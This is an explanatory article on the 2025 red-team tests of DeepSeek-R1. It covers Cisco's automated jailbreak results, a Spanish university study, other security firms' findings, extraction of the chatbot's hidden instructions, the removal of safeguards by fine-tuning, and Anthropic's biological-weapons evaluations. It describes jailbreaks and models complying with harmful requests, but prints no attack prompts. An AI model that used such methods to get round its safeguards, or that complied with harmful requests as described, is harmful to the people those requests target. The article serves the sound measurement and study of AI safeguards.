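# Red-team tests of DeepSeek-R1 and the presentation of weak AI safeguards as a threat from China

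## DeepSeek-R1 and how a model's safeguards are tested

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters (the "weights"), run them and modify them. In early 2025 security firms, academics and the American AI company Anthropic reported that R1 complied with most of the harmful requests they put to it. The press, American AI companies and the US government often presented this as a fact about a Chinese rival, although some American models did almost as badly in the same tests. The conclusions that the tests support depend on which form of R1 the testers used and what they counted as a failure.

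### The model and its versions

In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as performing on a par with o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. In the firm's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported that the model solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students, against 79.2% for o1. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' blind votes.

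DeepSeek-R1 drew attention more for its price and accessibility than for its capability, since other companies also had strong models. Cisco, the American networking company that published one of the first security tests, cited a reported training cost of about $6 million, compared with hundreds of millions for leading models. (Guo and colleagues give a figure of $294,000, but it covers only the reasoning training, not the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base.) DeepSeek also released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them commercially, while OpenAI kept the weights of o1 private. The US government had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for years, so a Chinese model at this level was news in Washington as well as in the industry.

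The name "DeepSeek-R1" covers several different models. The full one has 671 billion parameters, far more than a home computer can hold. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Four are retrained versions of open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two are retrained versions of open-weight Llama models from the American company Meta. Guo and colleagues trained them on 800,000 samples generated with R1 but gave them no reinforcement learning, the stage in which the full R1 received its safety rewards. A finding about a distilled model is therefore weak evidence about the full R1. The small models were good for their time. The 14-billion-parameter version ranked 5th of 105 tracked models at its release and ranks 139th of 257 now, according to Epoch AI's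 *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B* page. On 28 May 2025 DeepSeek released a revised full model, R1-0528, and some later tests used that one.

### Safeguards inside the model and around it

A language model trained only to predict text from web pages and books has no particular tendency to decline requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards by showing the model examples of good replies, including refusals, and then using reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's better replies. For R1, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with replies labelled "safe" or "unsafe", trained a separate model to tell the two apart, and used its scores as part of the reward. The scores covered R1's written-out reasoning as well as its final answer.

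A company that runs a model for the public can add a second layer of defence without changing the model itself. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls these system-level defences, as opposed to model-level ones. The most common is a filter on the model's inputs or outputs. Together, the training and the filters make up a model's safeguards, which the press often calls "guardrails".

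DeepSeek's own service has such a filter. According to Guo and colleagues, it first compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If a word matches, the system sends the exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with a written set of safety standards. DeepSeek-V3 checks whether the reply breaks those standards, and the system uses the result to determine whether to withdraw the reply.

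The filter makes a very large difference. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English and ran them with and without the filter. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

| DeepSeek's own test of R1 | Unsafe replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, model alone | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| Plain questions, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
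| Jailbreaks, model alone | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| Jailbreaks, with filter | 4.3% | 87.3% |

A tester using the same jailbreaks would have judged R1 nearly defenceless as a bare model but strict as a filtered service. The figures come from DeepSeek, which had an interest in making its service look good. Parts of the same safety report also use data from April 2025, so the filter it describes may differ slightly from the one that ran in January. But the gap between the bare model and the filtered service is too wide for either point to account for all of it.

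People could use R1 through DeepSeek's website and app, through its API, or by downloading the weights, and a test result for one may not hold for the others. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* shows that the website and app offered the model from the day of release. The API, which lets other companies' programs send text to DeepSeek's servers and receive replies, opened the same day. Guo and colleagues write that the filter is part of the "official DeepSeek service" but do not say whether the app and API had the same protection. The downloaded weights come with no filter. Whoever runs them decides whether to add one, and DeepSeek advises developers to do so. A user can also retrain the weights until the model stops refusing requests, a risk Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Cisco did not say in its account of its method which of the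 three it had tested.

### What an attack success rate measures

Red-teaming is the testing of a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. With language models it usually means putting a list of harmful requests to the model, often with a jailbreak, and counting what comes back. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines to answer. The attack success rate is the share for which the test obtained compliance:

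attack success rate = requests for which the test obtained compliance ÷ requests tried

The shares of unsafe replies and refusals don't have to add up to 100%, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. In DeepSeek's test of the bare model on plain questions, 25.2% of replies were unsafe and 5.6% were refusals. The other 69.2% were answers that the judge considered safe, such as those with a warning about the risks.

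Many testers take their requests from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful text requests and another 110 that come with images. The requests cover seven subjects, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and copyright. A classifier, itself a language model, marks each reply 1 if it carries out the request and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate is the average of these marks.

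The formula is simple, but each part of it involves a choice. In an invented example, a tester has 100 requests, 50 of them mild (such as a cruel joke about a colleague) and 50 grave. When the tester makes each request once, in plain wording, the model complies with 30 of the mild ones and 5 of the grave ones.

| Requests | Jailbreak | Tries each | What the judge counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
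| 50 mild, 50 grave | no | 1 | any reply that is not a refusal | 35% |
| 50 grave | no | 1 | any reply that is not a refusal | 10% |
| 50 grave | no | 10 | any reply that is not a refusal | about 65% |
| 50 grave | yes | 1 | any reply that is not a refusal | 40% |
| 50 grave | yes | 1 | only replies with usable detail | 16% |

The model is the same in every row. The third row assumes that each try at a grave request has an independent 10% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In the last two rows, the jailbreak gets answers to 20 of the 50 grave requests, but only 8 of those answers contain anything usable.

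Real tests differ in all these ways. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had classed as breaches of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged one a clear breach, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. A model that answers allowed requests like these gets a worse score even though it has broken no rule. The choice of requests also affects R1's scores. In DeepSeek's own test, the bare model scored only 35.0% for safety on HarmBench. Guo and colleagues put this down to copyright, because R1 would write out song lyrics on request. Copyright can explain only part of the result, since it makes up a quarter of HarmBench's text requests and R1 failed on 65% of them all.

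The number of tries can affect the measured success rate more than anything else. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, the number used in one published attack. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests to a version of Llama 2, took 50 replies to each, and got at least one compliant reply for 83% of the requests. An earlier study that tried the same requests once each on the same model reported 31%, though it used a different judge and output setting.

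The measured rate of harmful replies also depends on the judge used to classify them. Suppose two models both comply half the time, and an automatic judge classifies about 80% of each model's replies correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rates can still be 60% and 46%, if the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful replies and 30% of its harmless ones, but 76% and 16% of the second's. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how much a model could write before its reply was judged could move the rate by up to 30% with some of the cruder judges then in use.

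A reasoning model may write something harmful in its intermediate steps and then give a cautious answer, so testers have to decide whether to count the harmful reasoning. In DeepSeek's HarmBench tests, the bare R1 had a safety score of 35.0% with its reasoning visible and 58.0% with it hidden. DeepSeek also replaced HarmBench's standard classifier with OpenAI's GPT-4o because it found the standard one unreliable, so two HarmBench scores may come from different classifiers.

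Comparing headline percentages from different tests is therefore close to meaningless. Comparisons within one test are much better when every model gets the same requests, attack, number of tries and judge, though the judge may still be harsher on one model's style than on another's. Cisco ran an automated jailbreaking program on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench and counted the share for which the program found a jailbreak. Its widely quoted 100% for R1 shows what a determined attacker could get, not how often R1 would help someone who simply asked.

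### Compliance, accuracy and added danger

An attack success rate measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. Reports on R1 often conflated this with whether the answers are correct and whether they give malicious people anything they could not already get.

A model can comply with a harmful request and still produce nothing useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack with a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 and found the replies mostly vacuous or incoherent. They proposed a score that gives a refusal zero and any other reply the average of two marks from 0 to 1, for how specific and how convincing it is. A rambling reply with 0.2 on both gets 0.2, while a judge that looks only for refusals would give it 1. They compared several automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. The simplest judge,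 which searched for stock phrases of refusal, overrated the replies by 0.48 on average. HarmBench's classifier was off by only 0.01, so results based on it are more trustworthy on this point, at least for the models of 2024.

Even a specific and convincing answer may be wrong. To measure this in *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained or instructed models to refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. Accuracy fell by up to 92%, depending on the jailbreak. This loss seems to be shrinking. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average loss of 33.1% in a small Claude model and only 7.7% in a much more capable one. Neither group tested R1, but DeepSeek itself warned that stronger reasoning could make the dangerous plans its model produced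 under a jailbreak more workable.

Answering the last question requires a baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use the term marginal risk for the danger an open model adds to what already exists from closed models and older tools such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to biological weapons, and found that most past studies had not measured this added risk.

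The standard sets of requests do not measure it either. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that a significant part of HarmBench asks for things that a search engine would not readily supply, but they did not require this of every request. Souly and colleagues went the other way on purpose. They chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the replies would do no harm. A model could comply with every one of those and tell a criminal nothing new. To find out whether a model adds danger, testers need experts who know what is hard to find and what a would-be attacker lacks, and that is slower and more expensive work than running a list of prompts. (Cisco's whole assessment cost less than $50.)

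Getting this answer wrong matters more when a model's weights are open. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them, and by default it cannot see what anyone does with them. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can restrict it or switch it off. DeepSeek can tighten the filter on its own service and publish a safer successor, but copies of the January 2025 weights will keep behaving as they did at release.

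## What security firms and academics found in early 2025

Security companies began publishing tests of R1 within a week of its release. KELA, a firm that sells intelligence about cybercrime, reported on 27 January 2025 that it had jailbroken the model. Cisco, a group at two Spanish universities and several smaller firms published results around the same time, and Anthropic soon described a test on biological weapons. Cisco reported the best-known figure, an attack success rate of 100%. It also ran the same attack on five American models, and two of them did almost as badly.

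### The Cisco and University of Pennsylvania test

Cisco published its test on 31 January 2025. The testers came from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco had bought the year before. They used their jailbreaking program to try 50 random HarmBench requests on six models, two of which were reasoning models (R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview). Software wrote the attacks, which helps explain why the test cost less than $50. Software also detected refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks.

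The testers set every model's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at 0 a model always picks the most likely word. Cisco called this the most conservative setting and said it made the results reproducible. The setting only removes randomness and does not strengthen safeguards, although ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* described it as making the models follow their safeguards as strictly as possible.

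| Model | Developer | Weights | Requests jailbroken, of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | open | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | open | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | closed | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | closed | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | closed | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
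| o1-preview | OpenAI | closed | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

The counts follow from the percentages. The last column shows the underlying rates compatible with each result, given that the team tried only 50 requests. ITPro printed 26% for both Claude and o1-preview, but the Claude figure is a misprint. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36% for Claude, and SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives a range of 36% to 96% for the models other than R1 and o1.

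The rates for two American models, Llama and o1-preview, were 70 percentage points apart, while Llama, the worst American model, was only 4 points from R1. Country of origin therefore predicts little in this table. Openness is a somewhat better predictor, since the two open-weight models had the highest rates, but GPT-4o is closed and came close behind them. The only reasoning model besides R1, o1-preview, had the lowest rate.

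Cisco's summary contrasted R1 with other leading models, "which demonstrated at least partial resistance". Llama blocked two of the 50 requests. Cisco also cited o1 as an example of a frontier model that blocks most attacks, but only two of the five American models did so. It suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened R1's safeguards, although a comparison of six finished models could not test that. An early commenter on the post pointed out that the chart showed Llama and GPT-4o doing not much better than R1.

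### How far 50 requests can separate the models

A score of 50 out of 50 does not prove that the program could jailbreak R1 on every request in HarmBench. Suppose it could do so on a share *p* of them. The chance of 50 successes in a row is then *p*⁵⁰. If *p* were 0.90, that would happen about once in 200 samples, so 0.90 is hard to believe. The usual convention puts the lower end of a 95% range at the value where the chance falls to 2.5%:

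*p*⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.93

R1's underlying rate under this attack was therefore probably at least 93%. Llama's range runs from 86% to 99.5%, so the two overlap heavily.

If all six models faced the same 50 requests, as Cisco's description implies, a paired test compares them more sharply than overlapping ranges can. It uses only the requests on which two models differed, because a request that both models refused or both answered tells us nothing about which is weaker. R1 and Llama differed on two requests, and R1 was the weaker model on both. If the models were really equally easy to jailbreak, each difference would be like a coin toss. The chance that both tosses land the same way, whichever way that is, is

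2 × (½)² = 0.5

A difference as one-sided as this would turn up half the time between two equally weak models. GPT-4o held out on seven requests, and the same calculation gives 2 × (½)⁷, or about 0.016. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, so the test does separate R1 from GPT-4o. For Gemini, Claude and o1-preview the values are far below 0.001. (If each model had faced its own random 50 requests, the standard unpaired test would give 0.5 for Llama and 0.012 for GPT-4o, so the conclusions would not change.)

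The evidence on GPT-4o is moderate. The simplest correction for making five comparisons lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and GPT-4o's p-value of 0.016 is slightly above that. The test also cannot separate GPT-4o from Llama. Even if GPT-4o resisted both of the requests that Llama did, they would differ on five requests, giving a p-value of 2 × (½)⁵, or about 0.06. The same calculation applies to Claude and o1-preview, which were also five requests apart. But GPT-4o and Gemini are clearly different, however their failures overlapped. Cisco's sample supports a rough grouping but not an exact ranking. R1, Llama and GPT-4o are at the weak end, Gemini is in the middle, and Claude and o1-preview are at the strong end.

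Fifty requests are too few to reliably detect a gap of 4 percentage points, so a p-value of 0.5 doesn't show that R1 and Llama were equally weak, either. Because every attack on R1 succeeded, another model has to resist at least six requests for the difference to be significant in the paired test. If Llama's true attack success rate were 96%, the team would have needed about 150 requests to expect six such cases.

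The test is also poor at distinguishing between weakly defended models. An automated program that keeps trying will eventually break most of them, so their scores bunch together near 100% even if some would refuse an ordinary user much more often than others. R1, Llama and GPT-4o may have differed more in everyday use than they did under this attack. The test is therefore weak evidence both for the claim that R1 was uniquely bad and for the reply that Llama was just as bad.

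### Results by subject

Cisco also broke the results down by the six subjects the requests covered. R1 necessarily scored 100% on every subject. Llama resisted only two requests, so it did as badly as R1 on at least four subjects.

Of the results that ITPro reported, Claude's varied the most by subject. Cisco's program succeeded with Claude on 87.5% of cybercrime requests, compared with an average of 26.24% on the other subjects. These figures fit a sample in which Claude failed seven of eight cybercrime requests and 11 of the 42 others. That makes 18 failures in 50, or 36%, which also confirms that ITPro's overall figure was a misprint. Outside cybercrime, Claude's failure rate was about the same as o1-preview's overall rate.

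Cybercrime was thus a weak point for one of the two best-defended models, but the evidence is limited. Seven failures in eight requests are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%. The 50 requests covered six subjects, an average of about eight each, so drawing one or two different requests could have changed a subject's figure a great deal.

Cisco counted seven subjects in HarmBench but only six in its sample. SecurityWeek lists the seven as cybercrime, misinformation, chemical weapons, copyright violations, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. Fortune's (2025) description of the material R1 produced in the test matches all of these except copyright. Since R1 complied with every request, the missing subject was almost certainly copyright. A quarter of HarmBench's text requests concern copyright, so the chance of drawing 50 at random without getting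 any is less than one in a million. The team probably sampled from a part of HarmBench that has no copyright requests.

If so, the song lyrics that DeepSeek blamed for R1's poor result in its own HarmBench test played no part in Cisco's 100%.

### What Cisco did not disclose, and what it tested later

Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that tests companies' AI systems for weaknesses, and in its post on R1 it recommended that businesses add safeguards from outside suppliers. Cisco described the jailbreaking program as similar to the one in AI Defense and more capable than an attack method the team had published the year before. The post did not include the 50 requests, the models' replies or the number of attempts the program made on each request. Readers asked in the comments for the procedure, some harmless examples and the size of the R1 model Cisco had used.

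The most serious omission is the number of attempts, without which nobody can say how much more effort it takes to break a model at 64% than one at 100%. The choice of attack also affects the results. Mazeika and colleagues combined HarmBench's requests with 16 attack methods, while a Stanford leaderboard based on the same set puts each request to the model directly. Jailbreaks probably account for much of the gap between Cisco's 100% and the 65% that DeepSeek found with plain HarmBench requests, though the samples and judges also differed.

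Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* describes a later test in which Cisco's researchers spread their attacks over several messages in a conversation and tried them on eight open-weight models from China, the United States and France. The models included DeepSeek's V3.1 and a newer Llama. Success rates ranged from 25.86%, for a Google model, to almost 93%. Open weights alone therefore do not bring the success rate close to 100%, at least under this attack.

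Closed models also did much worse when the attacker could continue the conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 of them for Cisco. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with a single message and from 7.89% to 88.30% with several. The models' ranking also changed, so a model that looks safer than its rivals under one attack can look worse under another. Cisco's R1 test used only one attack. Cisco also changed how it described that test. When it introduced its 2025 report on the state of AI security, it presented the work as research into "advanced reasoning models like DeepSeek R1".

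### The Mondragon and Seville test

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), at Mondragon University and the University of Seville in Spain, used a much larger set of requests and a milder form of pressure in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*. They reported that DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers to 11.98% of the requests, compared with 1.19% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that was about to be released.

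Their tool, ASTRAL, uses a language model to write test requests that cover every combination of 14 harmful subjects, six writing styles and five kinds of persuasion. It wrote three requests for each combination, or 1,260 in total. The tool can search the web, and the team generated the requests in November 2024, so many concern that month's American election. The results are closer to what a user might get by asking with some effort put into the wording, because ASTRAL does not keep rewriting a request until the model complies.

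The team had another OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, classify each reply as safe, unsafe or unknown. They read every reply marked unsafe or unknown and kept the ones they agreed were unsafe. They did not read the replies marked safe, so both totals may be too low. They acknowledge that some of their decisions were debatable, such as those about civilian gun use, which a team in a country where it is more accepted might have judged differently. One reply they list as unsafe explains how technology companies allegedly track children online, a subject that newspapers cover.

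With 1,260 requests, the gap between 151 unsafe answers and 15 is far too large to be due to chance. It is less clear what the gap measures, for two reasons.

The first is the version of R1 the team tested. The full model was too large for their computers, so they ran what they call the "70B version" on their own server. DeepSeek made this distilled model by retraining Meta's Llama 3.3, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Arrieta and colleagues don't mention that it was based on Llama. The 12% is therefore the result for an American model retrained by a Chinese company, not for the full R1.

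It's also unclear how much of the 12% comes from DeepSeek's work. The retraining may have weakened the refusals Meta built into Llama, or the original Llama may already have answered many of the same requests. Arrieta and colleagues did not include a run of the original Llama on the same 1,260 requests, so their result cannot show that DeepSeek made the model less safe, though the company may well have done so.

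The other problem is that OpenAI filtered requests to o3-mini. The team had early access through OpenAI's safety testing programme, and the service rejected 565 of the 1,260 requests as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model. The team counted these rejections as safe responses. As they point out, they therefore compared an unfiltered model on a university server with a model behind a filter. Of the 695 requests that got through, o3-mini answered 15 (2.2%) unsafely.

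How o3-mini would have handled the 565 requests the filter blocked is unknown. To match the DeepSeek model's total, it would have had to answer 136 of them unsafely, or 24%. That is eleven times its rate on the requests that got through, but the filter presumably stops the worst requests, so a rate that high can't be ruled out. Without the filter, o3-mini was probably still the safer model, but by a smaller margin than ten to one.

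Older OpenAI models give a fairer comparison, because the same group had tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o with the same requests before OpenAI's service began rejecting requests in this way. Nobody had checked those results by hand, so the comparable DeepSeek figure is the unchecked one.

| Model | Replies the judge marked unsafe | Unsafe replies after checking by hand |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B distilled version | 161 (12.8%) | 151 (12.0%) |
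| GPT-4o | 79 (6.3%) | no check |
| GPT-4 | 59 (4.7%) | no check |
| o3-mini, behind OpenAI's filter | 20 (1.6%) | 15 (1.2%) |

(The last column also includes a few replies that the judge marked unknown.) On these figures, the DeepSeek model gave about twice as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o and nearly three times as many as GPT-4. An older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, seems to have done worse than the DeepSeek model, though no one checked that result by hand either. A twofold or threefold gap is still substantial, and it is in the same direction as the headline result. But a good part of the tenfold difference probably comes from o3-mini having a filter and being newer.

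The team also compared the severity of the unsafe answers, which neither their own percentages nor Cisco's measure. Many of o3-mini's unsafe answers were borderline, while most of the DeepSeek model's were plainly unsafe and often more detailed than necessary. Financial and property crime produced the most failures, followed by violence and terrorism. The model did better on child abuse, self-harm and sexual content. Arrieta and colleagues call their view of severity subjective and describe the report as preliminary. It shows signs of haste, and in places calls the model "DeepSeek-V1" or "DeepSeek-V2".

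### Tests by other security firms

Enkrypt AI, which sells testing and safeguards for companies' AI systems, compared R1 with other models. According to a summary on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, R1 was three times as biased as Claude 3 Opus, four times as likely as o1 to generate insecure code and four times as toxic as GPT-4o. The firm also found that R1 was 11 times as likely to generate harmful output.

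Each of the first three figures compares R1 with a different American model, so they cannot show how R1 would have ranked against any one of them overall. A multiple also depends heavily on how strict the other model is. If R1 was 11 times as likely to produce harmful output, the other model can have failed at most about 9% of the time, because R1's own rate cannot exceed 100%. In Cisco's test every model failed at least 26% of the time, so Enkrypt AI must have used milder attacks, easier requests or a narrower definition of failure.

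The same reasoning applies to any claim that R1 was a certain number of times worse than American models. In Cisco's test, R1's attack success rate was 3.8 times o1-preview's, 1.2 times GPT-4o's and 1.04 times Llama's. A writer could cite any of these ratios and accurately call it a comparison with a leading American model.

KELA called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT. On 29 January, Fortune (2025) quoted the firm as saying it had jailbroken R1 "across a wide range of scenarios", including requests about malicious software and explosives. This shows that R1's safeguards could fail on many subjects, but not how often they failed. Without failure rates for both models, the size of the difference cannot be determined.

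Several firms also found that R1 was susceptible to jailbreaks that had long been public and that other developers had already dealt with, according to SecurityWeek. The percentages don't reflect this. An old, well-known jailbreak takes no skill to use, so this finding is better evidence of what a casual user could have done with R1 than Cisco's automated attack is. It also suggests that DeepSeek had skipped some routine work. But the finding supports a comparison only with developers who had done that work, and Llama's score shows that not every American model could withstand a determined attack.

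Wallarm, which sells API security, jailbroke a DeepSeek model to find out how DeepSeek had trained it. ITPro reports that the model, DeepSeek-V3, then produced references to OpenAI models, which Wallarm took as a sign that DeepSeek might have used OpenAI's technology in training. This test has no bearing on how often R1 would help with a crime. In another case, SecurityWeek reports, researchers extracted the full set of hidden instructions that DeepSeek's chatbot receives before each conversation. After they reported the flaw, DeepSeek was able to fix it because it was in the company's own service.

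FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether R1's safeguards could be removed by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) published the findings in *Illusory Safety* on 3 February, three days after Cisco's. Fine-tuning is possible with open-weight models and with some closed ones, whose developers offer it as a paid service. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the safeguards of R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku were all "illusory and easily removed". Gemini had resisted 18 of the 50 requests in Cisco's test and R1 none, but that difference would have given little protection against someone able to fine-tune the models.

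## Anthropic's tests on biological weapons

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested R1 on biological weapons. It also measured whether the model could provide enough information to be useful to someone planning an attack, which the security firms had not done. The company published its findings in stages between February and September 2025, starting with a remark in an interview. It released the numbers more than four months after that.

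### From a remark to a set of figures

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the company's test of DeepSeek's model to Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk. TMTPOST reported his remarks on 8 February 2025 in *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025). Amodei said some of Anthropic's national security tests check whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or can't easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other the company had tested, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information.

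He added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next. He gave no figures and did not name the DeepSeek model or the models he was comparing it with. His remark also conflated whether a model can produce rare information with whether it refuses to. Judging by what Anthropic wrote a month later, DeepSeek's model probably had not supplied information that was both dangerous and hard to find, but a listener could easily have concluded that it had.

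On 6 March Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan, including a request for more government testing of AI models. It wrote that R1 had answered most questions about biological weaponization, even those worded with clearly malicious intent, but had not shown capabilities of direct relevance to national security. Saying that R1 answered "most" questions is a weaker claim than saying it had "absolutely no blocks". Anthropic also reported a different concern about its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, which showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development.

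Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave the first numbers on 25 June in testimony to a House of Representatives committee on competition with China. By then Anthropic had also tested R1-0528, the revised model that DeepSeek released in May. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) reports results for 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization that experts had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4 of them, and two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Clark did not name these two models, but they were presumably Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released in May.

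Clark wrote that both R1 models rarely refused but gave no count for the original, so there is no published figure to compare with Amodei's remark. The later model had some blocks, since it refused one question in six. DeepSeek may have strengthened its safeguards between January and May, or the original R1 may also have refused a few questions.

A member of Congress wrote to Clark that Claude models "consistently refuse" such requests. Clark (2025) then repeated the counts of 4, 13 and 12 in *Questions for the Record* in September. He also made Anthropic's plainest statement about the danger, that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks".

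### Refusals and ability together

Clark's testimony also compared what the models could do.

| Anthropic's test | R1 (January 2025) | R1-0528 (May 2025) | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization questions refused, of 24 | no figure | 4 | 13 and 12 (two Claude 4 models) |
| Pathogen evaluations, points out of 100 | about 17 | about 22 | about 50 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), over 80 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
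| Speedup in training another AI model | 0.4% | 8.5% | 26.25% (Claude Sonnet of October 2024), 200% (Claude Opus 4) |

The second row, which matters most for biological weapons, gives the total score on a set of evaluations about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out three months before R1-0528, scored more than twice as high. On most of Anthropic's other biodefence tests, R1-0528 did no better than the Claude model of October 2024.

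Clark estimated that both R1 models were about six months behind the American frontier when they were released. R1-0528 had improved most at coding. One set of tests had ten challenges in which a model had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled setting. R1-0528 solved three of them every time, while the original R1 had solved none of them more than about 80% of the time. The October 2024 version of Claude still beat R1-0528 on six of the ten.

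The score of over 80 for Claude Sonnet 4 seems inconsistent with what Anthropic had published a month earlier. Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models, a report on how it tested them, describes two long tests of the steps involved in acquiring a pathogen. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on these tests, and Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Clark may have used a different set of tests or given Opus 4's score as Sonnet 4's, but R1 scored far lower than the Claude model in either case.

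According to the system card, Anthropic took a score below 50% on those two tests as evidence that a model did not need its stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, and a score above 80% as evidence that it did. If Clark's figures came from similar tests, R1-0528 was well below the lower threshold and probably did not need those protections under Anthropic's rules. But it still fell short of the weaker standard, which includes training models to refuse dangerous weapons requests. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had released all its earlier models under that standard.

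R1 outscored the newest Claude models only on the hardest questions from one test about biological weaponization, where all of these models outscored human experts. Clark called R1's lead an interesting exception but did not explain it.

The result may be due to chance. Anthropic's system card describes a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, which may be the same test. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17 questions, and two older Claude models each beat them on 18. Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable because it depended on human graders. Scores on a small subset of the questions would vary even more.

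Refusals could also explain the result. If the newest Claude models declined some of the hardest questions and the graders gave no credit for refusals, R1 would have gained an advantage just by answering. Anthropic often avoids this problem by testing a version of Claude without its safeguards, but Clark did not specify which version it used here. Or R1 may in fact have known more about these questions, which would matter because a web search probably helps least with the hardest questions.

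With that exception, the model that refused least was also the less capable one. A crude calculation shows why both measures matter. R1-0528 answered 83% of the 24 questions and scored 22 on the pathogen evaluations. Claude Sonnet 4 answered about half of the questions, and the lower of its two scores in the system card was 55. Multiplying willingness by ability gives

R1-0528: 0.83 × 22 ≈ 18

Claude Sonnet 4: 0.5 × 55 ≈ 28

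By this measure, Claude would have given a malicious user more real help than R1-0528. The calculation is probably unfair to Claude, because it assumes a model is as likely to refuse a fairly harmless question as a very dangerous one. It also combines scores from different tests. But when two models differ this much in ability, their refusal rates alone cannot show which is more dangerous.

The system card also describes a trial with people, which comes closer to measuring the danger. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for those who also had Sonnet 4 without safeguards and 63% for those who had Opus 4 without safeguards. Every participant made critical errors. Anthropic had judged that the risk would be acceptable if the model multiplied scores by no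 more than 2.8, and Opus 4 multiplied them by 2.53.

This kind of trial measures marginal risk, but Clark reported no such trial for R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved participants' scores by 1.53 times, and R1-0528 did much worse than that model on the pathogen evaluations, so it would probably have helped participants less. Even someone with a good written plan would still be far from having a weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory trial in which participants who used Claude did not do measurably better than those who used only the internet. The trial had eight participants and fairly basic tasks, so it could not settle whether Claude helps with laboratory work.

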